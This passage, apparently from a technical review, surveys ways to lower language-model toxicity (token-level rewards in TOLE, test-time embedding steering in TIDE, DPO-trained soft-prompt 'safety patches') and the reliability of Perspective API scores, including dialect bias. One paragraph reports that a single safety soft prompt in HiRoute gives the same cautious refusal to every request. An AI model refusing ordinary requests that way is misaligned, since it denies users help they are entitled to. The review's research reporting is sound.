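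The score also doesn't show which tokens caused it. A continuation of 20 tokens gets one score, which the simplest methods apply to every token. If one token is an insult, training also discourages the other 19, and it takes many samples to undo this effect on the harmless ones. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback* reduces this problem by querying the Perspective API after every sentence. This gave lower toxicity in fewer training steps, and more fluent text, than scoring the whole text once.

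### A reward for every token

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, go further and give each token its own reward. They start from a version of Bayes' rule. If c is the wanted attribute, here "non-toxic", then

P(yᵢ | y₍<i₎, c) ∝ P(yᵢ | y₍<i₎) × P(c | y₍≤i₎) / P(c | y₍<i₎).

The fraction compares the classifier's verdict after token i with its verdict before. A token deserves little credit for a harmless verdict if the text was already clearly harmless. TOLE therefore rewards the change in the verdict:

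r = σ( P(c | y₍≤i₎) − P(c | y₍<i₎) ), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here is an example with invented numbers, for the continuation "rather stupid last night" after "The referee was".

| Token | Non-toxic before | Non-toxic after | Change | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rather | 0.96 | 0.95 | −0.01 | 0.498 |
| stupid | 0.95 | 0.15 | −0.80 | 0.310 |
| last | 0.15 | 0.17 | +0.02 | 0.505 |
| night | 0.17 | 0.18 | +0.01 | 0.502 |

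The changes add up to −0.78, the total change in the score for the whole text. Nearly all of it comes from "stupid". A single reward for the whole text would have given all four words the same low value.

The reward was inspired by Bayes' rule but uses a difference instead of a ratio. An insult in a harmless text might lower the probability of "non-toxic" from 0.90 to 0.45, and one in an already toxic text might lower it from 0.10 to 0.05. The ratio is the same in both cases, but the difference is nine times larger in the first. TOLE therefore penalises words that turn a harmless text toxic much more than words that make a toxic text worse.

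Like DisCup, TOLE looks only one token ahead, since each token's update uses that token's reward and no later ones. A classifier trained on unfinished texts might help by recognising words that tend to lead to insults. Li and colleagues tried this, but it changed sentiment accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, and they report no significant gain on toxicity.

### What the training changes

Li and colleagues adopt Zhang and Song's prompt design, in which an LSTM, a small network that processes a sequence one item at a time, produces the soft prompt's vectors. DisCup trains only the LSTM and leaves the language model frozen, and TOLE presumably does the same. Li and colleagues report that the trained parameters amount to 0.003% of the model, or about 23,000. That is too few to include the LSTM, which would have roughly ten million parameters if its input and output vectors matched GPT-2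 Large's width. The figure probably counts only the finished prompt vectors, since a developer can discard the LSTM after training.

The scorer is a classifier that they trained on the Jigsaw comments. They used the Perspective API only to evaluate the results, which makes the test more independent than Quark's. The API would have been impractical as the reward because TOLE needs a score after every token, which would mean 20 queries for a 20-token continuation. TOLE could work with a black-box scorer, but this experiment did not use one.

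In each round of training, the model continues openings from RealToxicityPrompts that are not in the test set, and the program stores each token with its context and reward in a pool. The program deletes old entries after a fixed number of rounds so that the soft prompt doesn't keep learning from text the model generated with an earlier version.

Before each update, the program sorts the rewards into groups of equal size and replaces each reward with a random value from its own group's range. In the example, "rather" and "last" might swap places, but "stupid" would stay in the lowest group. This is meant to stop the prompt from learning the classifier's small, arbitrary preferences. Call the new reward r̂. The update then follows

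E[ r̂ ∇ log π(yₜ₊₁ | y₍≤t₎) + α ∇H − β ∇KL ].

H is the entropy of the model's predictions, which is higher when the probability is spread over more words, so this term keeps the output varied. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a frozen copy of the starting model. (The paper prints a plus sign before the last term but describes it as a penalty, which requires a minus.)

Most of the tests of these components used sentiment, where the goal was to make continuations positive or negative:

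- Without the grouping and noise, fewer continuations had the right sentiment and the text was less varied. The noise slowed learning at first but led to a better final result.
- With one reward for the whole text in place of token rewards, training took much longer to reach the same accuracy.
- The number of groups (3, 5, 7 or 9) hardly affected the final result, though 5 and 7 groups learned fastest.
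- A stronger KL penalty made the text more fluent but weakened control slightly. The entropy term had little effect.

Grouping was the only component they tested on toxicity, so no experiment isolates the effect of token rewards on toxicity. With noise alone, the results depended heavily on how much noise they added. Adding grouping made the results more stable.

### Results on toxicity

The table shows results for GPT-2 Large on 10,000 non-toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) and on WritingPrompts (WP), a collection of creative-writing prompts not used in training. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Both PPO and Quark train all the model's weights with one reward per text.

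| Method | RTP, expected maximum toxicity | RTP, toxicity probability | RTP, perplexity | WP, expected maximum toxicity | WP, toxicity probability | WP, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.31 | 0.572 | 0.610 | 12.99 |
| Plain soft prompt | 0.302 | 0.360 | 29.21 | 0.442 | 0.363 | 30.10 |
| DisCup | 0.298 | 0.115 | 39.30 | 0.442 | 0.363 | 37.23 |
| PPO | 0.288 | 0.130 | 18.22 | 0.291 | 0.132 | 18.32 |
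| Quark | 0.237 | 0.118 | 17.23 | 0.268 | 0.102 | 17.19 |
| TOLE | 0.206 | 0.105 | 15.45 | 0.223 | 0.080 | 16.51 |

TOLE has the lowest toxicity on both sets. It lowers expected maximum toxicity by 61% on each, so the soft prompt seems to work on unfamiliar kinds of openings too. Perplexity rises by 37% and 27%, far less than with DisCup.

The comparison with the plain soft prompt is unreliable. The plain prompt's toxicity probability of 0.360 on RTP and both of its toxicity figures on WP are identical to those Lu and colleagues list for DAPT, and the two WP figures also appear in the row for DisCup. These are probably copying errors. The remaining figure, 0.302, is also surprising because it puts the plain prompt almost level with DisCup, while Zhang and Song found DisCup's output much less toxic.

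Human ratings provide a better comparison. Five students rated continuations from 0 to 10, with higher scores for less toxic text. TOLE averaged 8.2, Quark 7.9 and the plain soft prompt 7.0. On fluency, TOLE and Quark both scored 7.0 and the plain prompt 6.8. TOLE therefore probably does reduce toxicity more than the plain prompt, but its advantage over Quark is small.

In the original Quark paper, Lu and colleagues report toxicity probabilities of 0.035 for Quark and 0.044 for PPO, both far below TOLE's 0.105. One likely reason is that they trained on the same scorer that judged the output. Li and colleagues don't specify whether they trained Quark and PPO on their own classifier. If they did, their comparison is fairer, but it would still show only that a soft prompt with token rewards can match full training with whole-text rewards, because TOLE differs from the other two in both respects.

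The 61% reduction is also uncertain because the figures for unsteered GPT-2 Large come from older work. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) reports lower scores for the same model, with an expected maximum toxicity of 0.385 and a toxicity probability of 0.254. If the unsteered model would have scored similarly low in Li and colleagues' test, TOLE's reduction would be closer to 46%. Li and colleagues published code only for the sentiment experiments, so other researchers can't easily check the toxicity result.

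### Other uses of rewards since 2025

A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no other soft prompt trained on a toxicity reward. Recent work uses rewards to train other parts of the system. *Text Detoxification* (2025) trains a model to rewrite toxic sentences, first on a small set of example pairs and then with a reward for removing toxicity while preserving meaning. It uses LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the model's weights, instead of a soft prompt.

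*PRL* (2025) trains one language model to write prompts for another, frozen model, and rewards it based on how well the frozen model performs with each prompt. With a toxicity score as the reward, this approach could search for effective polite instructions, which would be readable, unlike soft prompts. Such a search would be useful given how much the wording mattered for Falcon-7B-instruct.

### Adjusting each input with TIDE

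*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) presents TIDE, a method that requires no training. TIDE changes the embeddings of the opening itself until the model's continuation is no longer toxic. It adds no vectors in front of the opening, and each adjustment applies to only one input.

Write X for the matrix of the opening's embeddings and Φ(X) for the toxicity score of the continuation that the model writes from it. TIDE adds small random changes to X, has the model write a continuation each time, and combines the scores into an estimate of the gradient:

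g = (1/N) Σ [ ( Φ(X + μUⱼ) − Φ(X) ) / μ ] Uⱼ

Each Uⱼ is a random matrix with the same shape as X, and μ sets the size of the change. Suppose the original continuation scores 0.80, one random change gives 0.60 and another gives 0.90. TIDE then moves X towards the first change and away from the second. It repeats this until the score falls below 0.5 or it has done ten rounds. A limit on the angle between the new and original embeddings keeps the new ones from drifting too far.

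This requires only ordinary runs of the model and access to its input embeddings, so the scorer can be a black box. It also avoids the zero gradient that Ajwani and colleagues faced, because TIDE makes random changes large enough to alter the text. When Saglam and Kalogerias converted the adjusted embeddings back into words, they always got the original opening. The model's output can therefore change a lot while every vector stays closest to the same word.

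They call the direction of the adjustment near-optimal, but the mathematical argument assumes that toxicity changes smoothly with the embeddings, which they acknowledge they can't verify. This assumption seems doubtful in their main experiments, where the model almost always picks the most probable token, so the text and its toxicity score tend to change in jumps.

### Results and cost of TIDE

Saglam and Kalogerias tested four base models on 1,199 openings that RealToxicityPrompts lists as challenging. They generated three continuations of each opening at a temperature of 0.1, so the results are not comparable with TOLE's. They computed the two usual measures, maximum toxicity and the toxicity rate, over these three continuations. Each cell gives the value without steering and then with TIDE.

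| Model | Parameters | Maximum toxicity | Toxicity rate | Perplexity | Mean time per opening with TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 0.591 → 0.156 | 63.9% → 0.3% | 4.13 → 5.53 | 4.4 s |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.547 → 0.151 | 58.8% → 0.2% | 3.36 → 4.57 | 4.5 s |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 0.341 → 0.144 | 29.5% → 0.3% | 4.28 → 4.20 | 2.9 s |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.572 → 0.184 | 61.7% → 6.0% | 3.54 → 5.21 | 9.0 s |

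The toxicity rates are so low partly because TIDE checks its output with the Perspective API and stops only when the score is below 0.5 or it runs out of rounds. To check for this, Saglam and Kalogerias scored the same text with Detoxify, an open-source classifier. They compared TIDE with RAD (reward-augmented decoding), which uses a trained reward model to reweight the candidates for each token. With RAD's strength set to give a similar perplexity, TIDE was clearly less toxic on Qwen3 (0.091 against 0.237), but the two scored almost the same on GPT-2 Large (0.114 against 0.121) and Llama 3.1 (0.123 against 0.127).

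On Llama 3.1, RAD does better than TIDE on one of the paper's own measures, the mean score over all three continuations, which is 0.150 for RAD and 0.164 for TIDE at nearly equal perplexity. RAD is also faster, taking about 1 second per opening compared with 9 for TIDE. TIDE's median is lower, at 3.3 seconds, because a few very toxic openings take up much of the time.

TIDE also has to score many texts. GPT-2 Large needs nine continuations per round and 3.2 rounds on average, or about 29 scored texts for each opening. Llama 3.1 needs about 54. A developer willing to score that many texts could instead sample ordinary continuations at a higher temperature and keep the least toxic one. Saglam and Kalogerias don't test this alternative, so it's unclear how much of the benefit comes from adjusting the embeddings.

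At a temperature of 1.0, continuations vary more, so TIDE has to average eight of them for every score. In a test with 25 continuations per opening, TIDE lowered GPT-2 Large's toxicity rate from 99.1% to zero, but raised its perplexity by 83%. It also lowered Qwen3's toxicity rate from 63.7% to zero, and raised its perplexity by only 4%.

### Model size

TIDE worked least well on Llama 3.1, the largest of the four models, which had by far the highest remaining toxicity rate and the largest rise in perplexity. But the models come from four families with different training data, and Saglam and Kalogerias tuned the settings separately for each, so this is weak evidence about the effect of size.

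Model size could matter for a method based on random changes, because larger models usually have wider embeddings. For an opening of 12 tokens, TIDE adjusts 15,360 numbers in GPT-2 Large and 49,152 in Llama 3.1. Saglam and Kalogerias note that the gradient estimate gets noisier as this count grows, and they used 16 random changes per round for Llama 3.1 instead of 8. TOLE doesn't have this problem, because it backpropagates through the language model and needs only the reward from outside the model.

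TOLE can learn only from toxic words that the model produces while sampling. This should not be an obstacle in larger models, because TOLE's training openings include toxic ones. The NVIDIA models continued such openings with toxic text about equally often at every size, and in the Gopher family the continuations became more toxic with size, up to about 7 billion parameters. It is not known whether the resulting soft prompt would influence a larger model as strongly as it does GPT-2 Large.

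## Soft prompts trained on preferences between safe and toxic answers

TOLE has to score every token the model generates during training, whereas training on preferences uses a fixed set of pairs, each with a safer and a more toxic continuation of the same opening. Arif and colleagues trained soft prompts of 50 vectors this way. The prompts lowered the toxicity of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters far more than a short written instruction did. In one of their tests, however, combining the soft prompt with others for gender bias and harmful requests undid most of the benefit.

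They call such a soft prompt a *safety policy patch*, by analogy with software updates. A company that has released a model with a safety problem could send its customers a file of a few megabytes to use with it until the next version comes out.

### Imitating a safer model

Training a patch requires two models, the one to be patched and a safer *reference model*. In the main experiments, the reference was a version of the same model that Xiaochen Li and colleagues had detoxified in 2024. The procedure needs only text from the reference model, so a commercial model accessed over the internet would also work.

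In the first stage, the reference model continues each opening by choosing its most probable token at every step. Ordinary prompt tuning then makes these continuations more probable in the patched model. Training would get more information from matching the reference model's full probabilities, as context distillation does, but commercial services often don't reveal them.

Arif and colleagues start the soft prompt from the embeddings of the sentences "You are a helpful assistant. Generate safe responses." and then adjust those embeddings during training.

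Training a patch for Llama-2-7B took 1,079 openings and about 1.7 hours on a graphics processor, while training the detoxified reference model takes an estimated total of about 96 processor-hours. The patch saves compute only if a suitable reference model already exists, because otherwise someone must first train one.

### Direct preference optimisation

The second stage uses *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. DPO needs no separate reward model, and the model doesn't have to generate new text during training. Each example consists of an opening x, a preferred continuation y_w and a rejected one y_l (for "winner" and "loser"). The loss is

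L(**P**) = − E[ log σ( β r ) ], with

r = log [ π_P(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x) ] − log [ π_P(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x) ].

π₀ stands for the model's probabilities without the soft prompt and π_P for those with it. σ is the same function as in TOLE's reward, and Arif and colleagues set β to 0.1. The first logarithm measures how much the soft prompt has raised the probability of the preferred continuation, and the second does the same for the rejected one.

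If the soft prompt has no effect, r is zero and the loss is 0.69. If it makes each token of a 20-token preferred continuation 10% more likely and each token of a 20-token rejected one 20% less likely, r is 20 × log 1.1 − 20 × log 0.8, or about 6.4, and the loss falls to 0.42.

To build the pairs, Arif and colleagues had both models write 25 continuations of each opening and scored them with the Perspective API, which they also used to evaluate the final results. The preferred continuation is the least toxic one from the reference model, and the rejected one comes from the original model. A pair enters the training set only if the two scores differ by more than 0.3 and the preferred continuation scores at most 0.5. The first condition excludes pairs with too little contrast, and the second excludes pairs that would teach the model to prefer toxic text to very toxic text.

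### Why the patch needs both stages

Arif and colleagues also trained patches with each stage alone. After imitation alone, the output was fluent but almost as toxic as without a patch, and the patched model favoured the preferred continuation in only about half the pairs, no better than guessing. DPO alone lowered toxicity but sharply raised perplexity.

The DPO loss probably explains the damage to fluency, because it depends only on how the preferred continuation's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. If the soft prompt made each token of the preferred continuation 10% less likely and each token of the rejected one 30% less likely, the loss would still fall, to 0.47. The probability lost by both must go to other text, which may well be gibberish. Starting with imitation makes this less likely, because the model then already writes fluent, fairly safe text when DPO begins.

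A patch's starting values strongly affect how well it works. On Llama-2-7B, 18% of openings had at least one toxic continuation when the patch started from the written instruction, compared with 66% when it started from random numbers. The instruction has almost no effect on toxicity when it is placed before the input as ordinary text, so it seems to be useful mainly as a starting point for training.

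### Results on challenging openings

Arif and colleagues tested the soft prompts on a held-out tenth of the roughly 1,200 openings that RealToxicityPrompts lists as challenging. One of their examples is a death threat, although they describe these openings as innocuous. With 25 continuations per opening, the soft prompts reduced expected maximum toxicity from 0.874 to 0.229 in Llama-2-7B, from 0.857 to 0.474 in Llama-3-8B and from 0.873 to 0.189 in Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model from Cohere. The written instruction "Generate safe responses" lowered it only to 0.810, 0.721 and 0.782, respectively.

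A second set of results uses five continuations per opening, including for toxicity probability. MMLU tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

| Model | Steering | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None | 0.782 | 92.5% | 8.80 | 45.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | Written instruction | 0.810 | 83.1% | 12.90 | 44.4% |
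| Llama-2-7B | Patch | 0.247 | 18.3% | 10.79 | 45.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | Reference model | 0.309 | 26.7% | 9.67 | 44.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 0.735 | 85.8% | 8.20 | 66.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Written instruction | 0.721 | 89.1% | 11.43 | 64.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | Patch | 0.296 | 23.3% | 13.87 | 65.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | Reference model | 0.250 | 17.5% | 9.29 | 65.6% |
| Aya-23-8B | None | 0.777 | 88.3% | 8.92 | 49.4% |
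| Aya-23-8B | Written instruction | 0.782 | 90.3% | 10.42 | 46.2% |
| Aya-23-8B | Patch | 0.081 | 1.7% | 12.99 | 44.0% |
| Aya-23-8B | Reference model | 0.157 | 7.5% | 10.77 | 48.2% |

The figures for the written instruction are the same in both sets, so Arif and colleagues probably didn't measure it again with 25 continuations. The fair comparison is therefore with the unsteered models in the table, and the instruction makes almost no difference to their results.

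The single three-word sentence that Arif and colleagues used is also a weak baseline. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), a paper on steering a model's internal activations, uses a much stronger one. It tests wordings that range from a simple ban on toxic content to a list of strict rules, and keeps the wording with the lowest toxicity that still gives coherent text. In Arif and colleagues' own tests, a short safety instruction did have an effect on models trained to follow instructions. It lowered the share of unsafe answers to harmful requests from 68% to 28% in a version of Llama-3-8B.

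The patched Llama-2-7B and Aya-23-8B were less toxic than the reference models they learned from. This is possible because DPO pushes the patched model away from its own toxic text as well as towards the reference model's safest text. With only 120 openings, though, the gap between 18.3% and 26.7% for Llama-2-7B could be due to chance.

### Conflicting figures for Llama-2-7B

Arif and colleagues report scores of 0.229 and 0.247 for Llama-2-7B with the toxicity patch, and 0.24 in a comparison with another training method. That comparison implies an unpatched score of 0.78, so it probably used five continuations too.

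The patched Llama-2-7B scored lower with 25 continuations than with five, and the number of continuations can't explain this. Drawing more continuations raises the highest score on average, and the other two patched models' scores did rise, from 0.296 to 0.474 and from 0.081 to 0.189. A repeat with a different random seed changed the patched models' scores by less than 0.01, so the two Llama-2-7B results may come from patches trained in separate runs.

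The tests of combined patches include two more results for the toxicity patch on its own. Expected maximum toxicity was 0.41 in one test and 0.052 in the other, which is 51% and 93% lower than for the unpatched model in the same test. The 0.41 comes from a test with 25 continuations, as does the 0.229, and Arif and colleagues don't explain the difference. There is good evidence that the patch reduces toxicity, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

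### Effects on fluency, knowledge and other inputs

The patches reduce fluency more than the abstract suggests. In the test with five continuations, perplexity rose by 23% for Llama-2-7B, 69% for Llama-3-8B and 46% for Aya-23-8B, while the reference models' perplexity was 10% to 21% above that of the originals. The perplexity scores came from Llama-2-7B, which may have made its own text look more fluent than that of the other two models.

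The Llama models' scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge, fell by only 0.6 and 0.1 points, while Aya-23-8B's fell by 5.4 points. Aya's accuracy on computer security questions fell from 66% to 52%, and its output became more repetitive. Aya had by far the lowest toxicity of the three models, so its patch may have steered it more strongly.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO overfits severely in safety training, which limits its practical benefit. Arif and colleagues checked for overfitting by applying the patches, without further training, to ATTAQ, a collection of questions meant to provoke harmful answers. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.615 to 0.222 in Llama-2-7B, from 0.562 to 0.273 in Llama-3-8B and from 0.583 to 0.102 in Aya-23-8B. All three patched models scored lower than their reference models,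 but perplexity again rose, by 42% to 62%.

Toxicity probability on ATTAQ was zero for two of the patched models and 16.7% for Llama-3-8B. All the rates in this test are multiples of 1/24, which suggests that it used about 24 questions. With so few questions, a model with a true rate of about 10% could still score zero.

### Comparison with LoRA

A common way to adapt a model cheaply is *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation). It keeps a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two much smaller trainable matrices:

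W_new = W + BA

In Llama-2-7B, a typical W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns, so at a *rank* r of 16 they have 131,072 numbers in total. LoRA uses such a pair for each of many matrices throughout the network, while the patch changes only the input.

Arif and colleagues trained both on the same data with the same two stages. The table shows their results on Llama-2-7B.

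| Method | Trained numbers | Training time | Extra time per answer | Expected maximum toxicity | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 40 million | 2.14 hours | 24% | 0.21 | 73% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 2.5 million | 2.00 hours | 22.5% | 0.24 | 69% |
| Patch | 0.2 million | 1.70 hours | 2.5% | 0.24 | 69% |

The patch reduces toxicity almost as much as rank-16 LoRA, with about 200 times fewer trained parameters. LoRA still did slightly better when Arif and colleagues trained both methods on 20% or 50% of the data.

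After training with LoRA, an operator can add BA to W once, and the model then runs as fast as before. The extra 24% presumably applies when the program keeps B and A separate from W, which makes them easier to remove.

When Arif and colleagues tested other settings, lengthening the patch from 50 to 100 vectors lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.24 to about 0.14. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered it to about 0.12, while perplexity rose from 10.8 to about 13.2. Both toxicity results are well below LoRA's 0.21, which casts doubt on their conclusion that LoRA is the better choice if low toxicity is all that matters. However, LoRA might also improve with other settings.

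A higher β left less toxicity, the opposite of what would be expected from the usual account of DPO. In that account, a higher β keeps the trained model closer to the original, so it should leave more toxicity. Arif and colleagues treat β as the strength of the preference signal and don't discuss the discrepancy.

Longer patches helped, whereas much longer soft prompts did worse in DisCup. Starting from a written instruction may make long soft prompts easier to train, but nobody has tested this.

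### Combining patches for several problems

A company would probably want to fix more than one problem at a time. Arif and colleagues therefore trained a second patch, for gender bias, on Llama-2-7B and used the two patches in sequence, with a separator between them. They also trained a single patch of 100 vectors on both problems. The last column shows the share of generated sentences that contain a gendered word such as "he" or "she", which the bias patch should lower.

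| Patch | Expected maximum toxicity | Sentences with a gendered word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.781 | 34.0% |
| Toxicity | 0.052 | 30.4% |
| Bias | 0.053 | 0.8% |
| Toxicity, then bias | 0.040 | 5.6% |
| Bias, then toxicity | 0.056 | 28.0% |
| One patch for both | 0.111 | 12.4% |

Toxicity stays low whichever patch comes first, but the bias patch works well only when it comes second, next to the input. When the toxicity patch comes between the bias patch and the input, gendered words are almost as common as with the toxicity patch alone.

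The bias patch lowers toxicity as much as the toxicity patch does, although its training did not involve toxicity. It may do this by making the model ignore the opening it is given to continue. In examples from Vicuna-7B, a chat model, the patched model continued both "My friend likes gray color, and" and "My friend likes collecting, and" with the same description of a sociable person who enjoys travelling. Text like this will rarely be toxic, whatever the opening.

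The toxicity figures in this test are also inconsistent. Arif and colleagues report a toxicity probability of 55.2% for the unpatched model and an average highest score per opening of 0.781. But if only 55.2% of openings had a continuation scoring 0.5 or more, that average could be at most 0.552 × 1 + 0.448 × 0.5, or 0.776.

Another test, with 25 continuations per opening, gave much worse results. It added a third problem, harmful requests that the model should refuse, and compared three ways to combine the training:

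- *In sequence*: one soft prompt learns to reduce toxicity, then bias, then unsafe answers to harmful requests.
- *Stacked*: each problem has its own soft prompt, and the program places all three in front of the input.
- *Averaged*: the program takes the average of three separately trained soft prompts, number by number.

| Patch | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Safe answers to harmful requests |
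|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% | 10% |
| Toxicity only | 0.41 | 43% | not reported |
| In sequence | 0.71 | 85% | 94% |
| Stacked | 0.78 | 93% | 100% |
| Averaged | 0.86 | 99% | 8% |

Training the patches in sequence and stacking them solved the last problem but lost most of the progress on the first. Since toxicity always came first, the test can't show whether progress on toxicity is especially easy to lose or whether any problem trained first would have suffered. Arif and colleagues conclude that simply placing patches one after another combines them into a patch for several risks, but the second test contradicts this.

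Averaging failed on all three problems. This isn't surprising, because the model responds to a soft prompt as a whole, and the midpoint between two working soft prompts may not resemble either. Averaging the embeddings of two written instructions word by word would fail in the same way.

Averaging soft prompts can work better when they are trained that way. In *HiRoute*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use DPO to train four soft prompts, one each for cybercrime, economic crime, privacy violations and violence. A small network called a router estimates how strongly each category applies to a request, and these estimates are used as weights to add up the four soft prompts. Training uses this weighted sum, so the soft prompts are trained to work as a mixture. Even so, on two models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral and Zephyr, the mixture was less safe than a single soft prompt for all categories.

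| Soft prompt | Mistral, safe answers | Mistral, helpfulness | Zephyr, safe answers | Zephyr, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | not reported | 62.7% | not reported |
| Single | 91.5% | 5.3 | 93.0% | 6.1 |
| Weighted mixture | 71.0% | 7.4 | 72.5% | 7.2 |

The single soft prompt tends to produce the same cautious refusal for every request, while the mixture gives more specific advice. Chen and colleagues therefore use both, and update them in turn during training so that they interfere less with each other. If the router classifies a request as harmless, the program adds no soft prompt. The same check would also help with toxicity patches, which otherwise reduce the model's fluency and knowledge on every input.

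Interference remains a problem for other methods of this kind. *MOSAIC* (2026), which trains a few removable vectors for each safety category, lists it among the main difficulties, along with the rapidly growing number of possible combinations.

### No test of size for toxicity

The three models in the toxicity test have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so size does not explain the differences between them. In the test with five continuations, the two 8-billion-parameter models had the smallest and largest reductions in toxicity, 60% for Llama-3-8B and 90% for Aya-23-8B.

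The choice of reference model doesn't explain these differences either. Arif and colleagues also trained each patch on text from the other two families' reference models. Expected maximum toxicity ranged from 0.081 to 0.097 in Aya-23-8B, from 0.188 to 0.247 in Llama-2-7B and from 0.256 to 0.296 in Llama-3-8B. It depended much more on which model received the patch than on which model supplied the text. The differences could come from the training data or from how well the fixed training settings suit each model.

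They compared two sizes of one model family only for gender bias, in Vicuna. Patches removed gendered words from the output of both the 7-billion- and the 13-billion-parameter model. A second measure compares the probabilities the model gives to female and male words, and is zero when they are equal. It fell from 0.64 to 0.26 in the smaller model but only from 0.45 to 0.43 in the larger one. The larger model's reference version reached 0.14, so a bigger drop was possible. This is consistent with DetoxiGen's weaker effect on Llama-2-70B, but the comparison tested only one patch per size and measured gender bias rather than toxicity.

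Arif and colleagues mention a 70-billion-parameter model only to compare download sizes. The three models tested in newer work by Chen and colleagues all have 7 billion parameters. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) trains soft prompts to reproduce the behaviour of guard models, which check inputs and outputs for harmful content. It reports that soft prompts consistently outperform LoRA on Llama 3, Qwen2 and Gemma 2, unlike in the test by Arif and colleagues. Its safety benchmarks cover harmful requests and answers, not the continuation of toxic text. A limited search found no 2026 study that trained preference-based soft prompts on several sizes of one model family and measured toxicity.

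## How far the toxicity scores can be trusted

Most experiments measure toxicity with the Perspective API, so its errors could affect nearly all of them. Comparisons with human ratings suggest that it detects large reductions in toxicity well, but that its scores mean much less when a model rarely writes anything toxic. Jigsaw has also changed the API over the years, so figures from different papers are hard to compare.

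### Human ratings of detoxified models

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used a training filter, an output filter and PPLM to detoxify a 1.4-billion-parameter DeepMind model, and had people rate the output. The training filter removed documents with high Perspective scores from C4 before training, and its strictest version kept only 22% of the documents in C4. The output filter sampled up to four continuations from the trained model and returned the first one that a separate classifier rated as almost certainly harmless, or the least toxic one if none passed.

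The table shows toxicity probability and the rank correlation between Perspective scores and human ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean the API and the raters ranked the texts in the same order.

| Method | Non-toxic openings | Toxic openings | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| PPLM | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Strict training filter | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
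| Output filter | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Both filters | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Both filters and PPLM | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.49 |

For each setting, Welbl and colleagues selected 300 continuations of up to 100 tokens. They included many with high scores and weighted the results to correct for this. At least three people from a pool of 49 rated each text. On average, human ratings fell along with the automatic scores, so the methods reduce toxicity.

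The API and the raters disagreed about the texts that still scored high. Among continuations scoring above 0.75, the raters found far fewer toxic ones after detoxification than before. After strong detoxification, most of these high scores were false alarms, including 0.90 for a description of a beer and 0.95 for an advertisement for double bass lessons. The high correlation in the last row is weak evidence of agreement, because that setting left only three texts above 0.75 to rate.

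False alarms make up a larger share of flagged texts as toxic texts become rarer. Suppose a scorer flags 80% of toxic texts and 0.1% of harmless ones. If 5% of a model's texts are toxic, only about 2% of the flagged texts are false alarms. If detoxification lowers the toxic share to 0.05%, about 71% are. A small difference in scores between two strongly detoxified models may then mostly reflect the scorer's mistakes.

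Reading the score as a probability can mislead, because the chance that a text with a given score is toxic depends on how common toxic texts are in the collection. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw adjusted the scores on a dataset in which half the comments are toxic. Even if a score of 0.75 meant a 75% chance of toxicity in that dataset, it would mean only about a 3% chance in a collection where 1% of texts are toxic.

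The length of a text also affects how reliable its score is. Welbl and colleagues warn that the usual 20 tokens often give too little context for a judgement, and that cutting off a text can turn the start of a harmless word into "ass". Their automatic results were similar overall when they used longer texts and removed incomplete sentences. For very long texts, Hartmann and colleagues report that the API scored only the first 501 characters. Jain and colleagues allowed continuations of up to 512 tokens, or roughly 2,000 characters, so much of their text may not have affected the scores.

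### Dialect and identity words

The API also makes more mistakes on some dialects than on others. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report that "I saw his ass yesterday", which is harmless in African American English, scored 95% for toxicity, while "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%.

In their main experiment, Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled. The first classifier wrongly labelled 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English associated with white users. For the second, which identified abusive tweets, the corresponding error rates were 26.0% and 4.5%. These rates don't apply directly to the Perspective API, although the paper cites evidence of similar bias there.

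Part of the problem comes from the people who label the training data. Sap and colleagues had crowdworkers rate 1,351 tweets on whether anyone could find them offensive. For tweets in African American English, the average rating was 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell to 0.44 when the instructions drew attention to the dialect or to the author's likely race.

Welbl and colleagues found a similar gap in text that their unfiltered model generated from tweets in the two dialects. Toxicity probability was 0.72 when the tweets were in African American English and 0.59 when they were in white-aligned English. But human raters found almost the same average toxicity in 100 continuations for each dialect (0.11 and 0.10).

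Words for minority groups also raise the score. After strict filtering of the training data, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay", up from 4.1% before. One of the researchers checked 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and the rest unclear.

### What detoxification removes along with toxicity

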